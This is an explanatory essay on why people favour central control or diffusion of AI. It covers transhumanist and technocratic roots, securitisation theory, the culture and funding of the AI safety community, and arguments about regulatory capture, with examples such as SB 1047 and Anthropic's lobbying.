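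Nobody has measured any of these numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that we have neither a track record nor known rules for AI catastrophes, and that forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. The risk of lasting tyranny is no easier to estimate. Caplan's figures run from 0.1% to 25%, and they concern world government over a thousand years, not the licensing of AI companies. In the first example, control is clearly the better choice with his lowest figure and the worse one with his highest.

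More research might narrow the probability estimates, but not the disagreement over how bad tyranny is. Someone who thinks mainly of people alive today may regard even a harsh dictatorship as much better than mass death, while someone who cares a great deal about the distant future may think permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help whichever forecast is right, as securing hospitals and screening DNA orders probably would. They acknowledge that open release doesn't meet this standard. They think it would make society more resilient if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously favour openness for now and want governments to be ready to change course, although no government can take back models that companies have already released.

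## How have historians and social scientists explained these movements?

Nobody yet knows whether central control or diffusion of AI is more dangerous, though many people feel certain. Historians and social scientists explain the belief in control in several ways. Some trace it to old ideas about rule by scientists, some to the political effect of calling something an existential threat, and others to a close community with rich donors or to companies that would profit from regulation. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and none fits every supporter of control.

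### Scientists as rulers

Transhumanists want people to use technology to improve themselves radically, perhaps until they are no longer human. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), Bell and Taillandier trace the movement's ideas about world order from the 1920s to Nick Bostrom. They start with two British socialists, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Both thought that science was advancing faster than morality, and that the best remedy was a world government run by experts. Haldane hoped that biologists would make people less nationalistic by engineering their emotions. Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead. In 1929 he imagined enhanced humans moving into space and leaving the Earth as a "human zoo", managed so cleverly that its inhabitants would not realize it was one. Bostrom's superintelligent singleton, which people might hardly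 notice from day to day, is a much kinder version of this idea.

The biologist Julian Huxley, the first head of UNESCO, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. He rejected Soviet planning and put his hopes in education, international organisations and a single world culture. Later the movement's centre shifted to the United States, where it split. The extropians, a libertarian group around the philosopher Max More, distrusted all government. Many wanted private companies to take over policing and defence, and some proposed settlements in international waters. Bostrom took part in their mailing list, but in 1998 he co-founded an association open to other political views. By 2002 he was arguing that preventing human extinction could justify overriding a country's sovereignty.

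Bell and Taillandier find vanguardism, the belief that an enlightened minority should steer everyone else through a great change, in both the socialist and liberal branches. For Haldane that minority was biologists, and for Huxley it was a cosmopolitan elite working through international bodies. In Bostrom's work it could eventually be a machine. Bell and Taillandier therefore read his singleton as a form of "technocratic internationalism", which would solve problems that quarrelling states cannot, while leaving capitalism and the existing states largely in place.

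Technocratic internationalism is older than transhumanism. The political scientist Jens Steffek wrote a history of it in 2021, *International Organization as Technocratic Utopia*. Its supporters try to overcome divisions between nations by focusing on the technical side of international order rather than its politics, according to E-International Relations' summary of his definition. In the early 19th century the French theorist Henri de Saint-Simon wanted scientists and technicians to lead a world council. In 1919 Raymond Fosdick, soon to be a senior League of Nations official, expected the League's duties to be "more non-political than political". After the Second World War, the political scientist David Mitrany hoped that international agencies would meet people's practical needs so well that political differences would matter less. The campaigns for an international air force and an atomic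 authority fit the same pattern, although Zaidi, their historian, doesn't use the term "technocratic internationalism".

This history helps explain why supporters of control often present a political choice as a technical one. Under Hassabis's plan, for example, experts would choose the tests that a frontier model must pass. But someone also has to decide how much danger to accept in return for a useful medicine, and expertise in AI does not settle that. E-International Relations warns that technical language can hide such choices, and gives examples of engineers and League officials whose supposedly neutral projects helped sustain European empires. Still, some technical bodies have been useful. The telegraph and postal unions of the 19th century made it easier to send messages abroad and gave small states a say in the rules.

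The main weakness of this explanation is that the extropians inherited many of the same ideas and reached the opposite conclusion about government. People without transhumanist sympathies have also argued for world government. Bertrand Russell, a prominent critic of Haldane and Bernal's utopianism, wanted a world authority so much that he was willing to threaten war for it. Reading the singleton as technocratic internationalism is also too narrow, because Bostrom's definition covers a dictatorship or a shared moral code as well as a wise machine. Even one person can draw opposite conclusions from the same tradition, as Goertzel did when he proposed the AI Nanny in 2011 and criticised "AI vanguardism" in 2015.

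### Calling something an existential threat

In political science, "securitisation" is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) describe it in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a politician or expert tells an audience that something they value, usually their country, is in mortal danger. If the audience agrees, the government can take measures that people would normally reject, such as acting in secret or ignoring the usual procedures. The theory is about what people will accept once they believe in the danger, whether or not it is real.

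Suppose a minister could make two claims about a new AI model, both of which could be true. If the minister says that the model gives bad medical advice, the ministry will probably publish a draft rule and wait months for comments. If the minister says that terrorists could use the model to kill a million people next week, the company may have to switch it off that evening.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that when all of humanity is said to be in danger, a "global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states will decide what humanity is and what would protect it. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is a condition that might lead to harm later. A government can give up its emergency powers after defeating an enemy, but it can never finish removing every possible risk. They think this leads to proposals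 like Bostrom's panopticon, which would watch everyone to guard against inventions that don't exist yet.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are more worried about talk of threats. They analysed 25 American texts on AI by government bodies, technical experts and journalists, and counted which themes appeared together. "Adversary" appeared with militarisation 18 times and with regulation once. "Risk" appeared with regulation 66 times and with militarisation 27 times. They conclude that governments should manage AI as a risk, through ordinary regulation, instead of looking for an enemy. The researchers chose this small sample themselves, and it shows how people talk about AI, not what powers governments gained as a result. But President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which they class as mainly about risk, gives their view some support, because it did not create a permanent emergency and President Trump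 revoked it in January 2025.

If appeals to human survival easily won exceptional powers, governments should often have granted them. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears, who died in 2023, found that they usually had not. His dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, compares the atomic talks of the 1940s, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and the debate over AI since 2014. No world authority can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders hear two competing stories, one in which everyone is in danger and one in which a rival country is the danger. Sears argued that three things decide which story wins:

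- how stable the balance of power is
- how strong the domestic groups on each side are, and what they want
- what the leaders themselves believe about the threat

When the national story wins, leaders build up their own country's power even if this makes the danger to humanity worse.

According to *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), Sears thought the great powers had treated nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as existential dangers and acted on them, but had not done so for climate change, AI or the international control of atomic energy. Belfield questioned some of these verdicts. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which makes the convention a questionable example of success. He also thought Sears had overlooked a success, the superpowers' agreement to limit missile defences. Because there are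 only three detailed cases, changing the verdict on even one matters a lot.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to explain why states keep a technology even after they recognise its danger. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, argues that people see nuclear weapons as making major wars rarer but far worse. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, a president faces a risk of about 4% over a four-year term, while the risk over a century is about 63%. Each president therefore has a reason to leave the problem to the next one. The author thinks AI could follow the same pattern if each new model brings a large profit and only a small added risk.

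This research counts against the fear that anyone who invokes human extinction can easily take power. In 2026, appeals to national security had much more effect than appeals to extinction, both in the blacklisting of Anthropic and in Trump's refusal to slow AI development. Hobson and Corry could fairly answer that a powerful state may pursue its own interests in humanity's name, as Chinese state media accused Amodei of doing. But for anyone worried about emergency powers, talk of beating China deserves at least as much attention as talk of extinction.

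### A close community with rich donors

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how AI safety became a field. They describe its members as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a university club, read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and decide to work on the dangers of AI. Later, as an employee of an AI company, that person might read new safety research on the field's forums.

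Much of the field's money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from donors who care especially about the distant future. Bell and Taillandier cite more than $300 million in AI safety funding since 2015. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried started another large fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt that November. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that some computer science professors had used the fund's grants to take a term off teaching without looking into the ideas behind the money. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that included her study, said that nonprofits connected to the movement were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

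This is good evidence that money and personal contacts helped the ideas spread, but it explains less about why people find them convincing. Ahmed had wondered whether the community would still exist a year after the study began, but it grew even after Bankman-Fried's fund closed. ChatGPT came out in the same month as the bankruptcy and probably had far more influence on public opinion. Some of the best-known people to warn about extinction also came from outside the community. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spent decades on neural networks before they became worried, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

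Ahmed and colleagues also decided not to study other communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Other fields, such as physics, also have their own jargon and prizes. The critics are a fairly small circle too, and Jenna Burrell, the other editor of the journal issue, told Hendrix that its contributors reviewed one another's papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped the links between more than 6,000 papers and found a divide between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as discrimination.

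People close to the field have accepted part of the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses Ahmed's finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders could challenge their claims. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many members of the community write, engaged less with the criticism. Two of the three comments under a post about Ahmed's paper were about how hard it was to read.

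The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more hostile argument. In a 2024 paper, introduced on the page *The TESCREAL Bundle* by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the effort to build AGI to a set of overlapping movements. They call these movements TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to the paper's abstract, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the movements have roots in Anglo-American eugenics and retain attitudes such as racism and ableism. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test an AGI for safety because, unlike a bridge or a medical scanner, it has no specific purpose to test it against.

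Torres, who was part of the movement for ten years, told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of why the leading AI companies exist. The history of DeepMind supports this. Its founders were interested in superintelligence years before Google bought the company, and in 2010 Hassabis spoke at a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, where he was also looking for investors.

The evidence for the link with eugenics is mixed. Haldane and Huxley both supported eugenics, and in 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he sent to the extropians' list in 1996. But Bell and Taillandier report that Bostrom rejected socialist eugenic planning. He wanted parents to choose genetic enhancements for their children, with the state subsidising those it thought beneficial and banning harmful ones. The link between eugenics and central control of AI is weaker still, because a proposal to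 license large training runs doesn't depend on any view about heredity.

James Hughes, the left-wing transhumanist who defended transnational governance, replied to Gebru and Torres in a 2023 essay with Eli Sennesh. Hughes and Sennesh argued that the TESCREAL idea resembled a conspiracy theory and neglected left-wing futurists. The comparison to a conspiracy theory is too harsh, since Gebru and Torres document many real connections between people, though those connections don't show that the people want the same thing.

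Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) also group together people who disagree about controlling AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered politics or the power of large technology companies. This is a useful finding about the academic literature, though they acknowledge that blogs and other unreviewed writing dominate the debate. They also say that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped bring concern about existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. But both men are well-known opponents of strict AI regulation, and putting them in the same camp as MIRI can't explain why some people in this world want control and others spend heavily to prevent it.

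### Do companies want rules that keep rivals out?

An industry has captured its regulator when the rules serve the industry instead of the public. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that this usually happens, because a few companies with a lot at stake lobby harder than millions of customers with a little at stake each. A costly rule can even help a large company by hurting its smaller competitors more. If every AI developer had to pay $10 million a year for audits, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of it on them, but a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend a fifth and might have to close.

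In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan makes a broader version of the charge from the left, arguing that executives who warn about superintelligence make themselves look indispensable, attract investment and distract from harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. He calls Anthropic's concern for safety "elaborate safety theatre", but grants that theorists of superintelligence clarified some real questions about control.

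Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagrees with Sacks. After years of covering companies, he thinks Clark and Amodei mean what they say. He also reports a sharper objection from the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but says that by building AI anyway, they make it seem acceptable for everyone else to build it.

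One way to test the capture theory is to look at which rules companies supported. California's bill SB 1047 would have required safety tests and made developers of very expensive models liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some from companies that opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

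Three of the largest companies fought the most important safety bill of the time, which counts against the view that they want safety rules to protect them from competitors. But their opposition doesn't show that they put the public first. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the large companies but not most start-ups.

OpenAI's record is similar. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. A company that mainly wanted a protected market would have supported licences both times. It seems more likely that OpenAI wanted goodwill in 2023, or that Altman changed his mind as the political mood changed.

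The evidence is mixed on whether commercial self-interest explains Anthropic's positions. Its proposed federal rules would spare small start-ups, and Amodei saw little use in a ban on Chinese open models, which would have removed some of the company's cheapest competitors. But Anthropic might gain from the chip controls he supports, from federal rules that override stricter state laws, and from a slowdown while it is ahead.

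Accepting a loss for a belief is useful evidence of sincerity. Anthropic lost a customer in its dispute with the Pentagon and gave its rivals an opportunity. It may have expected its reputation to improve, but it could not have counted on a government blacklist being good for business. Some individuals risked more. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Someone who leaves an AI company to warn about it, as Jacob Coxon did in 2026, gains little from rules that protect his former employer. Resignations are good evidence that some employees are sincere, but they don't explain why a company lobbies for a particular clause.

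Regulatory capture cannot explain the strictest proposals. MIRI's proposed treaty would stop every company from building more powerful models, so no company would gain a protected market for them.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral and commercial motives can support the same rule. In parts of the American South, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the ban closed the legal shops. Politicians could please both while talking only about morality. Commercial interests often explain the details of a rule better than they explain why anyone wanted it. A researcher may want licensing to prevent a pandemic, for example, while their employer's lobbyists make sure the licence suits the company. In 1946 Baruch sincerely wanted international control of the bomb, but one of his advisers, Fred Searls,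 came from the mining company Newmont, and Baruch's plan left uranium mining in private hands.

A government can also become dependent on an industry without anyone planning it. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford researchers counted for 2022. About 70% of new AI PhDs now go to work in industry, up from about 20% two decades ago. A regulator may therefore have to ask the companies it supervises what their models can do and how to test them, which would be a problem even if every executive were honest.

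### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If a man who sells smoke alarms tells you that the wiring in your house is dangerous, his interest in a sale is a reason to have an electrician check, but the wiring may still be dangerous. Similarly, Haldane's support for eugenics is not evidence about whether a company can recall a model after publishing its weights, and Anthropic's profits are not evidence about whether its agents can break out of a test.

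The source of a claim matters more when we have to take someone's word for it, as we do with many claims about AI, especially estimates of the chance of human extinction. If ten researchers all estimate 10%, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached the number independently than if they all took it from the same essay. Ahmed's research on shared forums and careers advice gives us a reason to give less weight to agreement within the AI safety community. It doesn't give us a reason to think the true number is lower, since a group that repeats one person's estimate could be too optimistic as easily as too pessimistic.

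These studies can also show who had no say in writing the rules. *Whose Safety?* (2026) points out that AI companies designed their published safety frameworks internally, without democratic debate or consultation with the communities that AI affects. This may help explain why the frameworks focus more on catastrophes than on harms such as racial discrimination. That criticism would be valid even if Gebru and Torres were wrong about eugenics. A company could address it by consulting more people while keeping its tests for biological weapons.

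Opponents of control have interests of their own. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips, and Sacks was a technology investor before he joined the government. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* notes that Thiel had money in AI companies, including Palantir and OpenAI, when he warned that fear could lead to harmful overregulation of AI. Academic critics don't usually own shares in AI companies, but they compete with safety researchers for grants and government attention.

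In 2025 Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.
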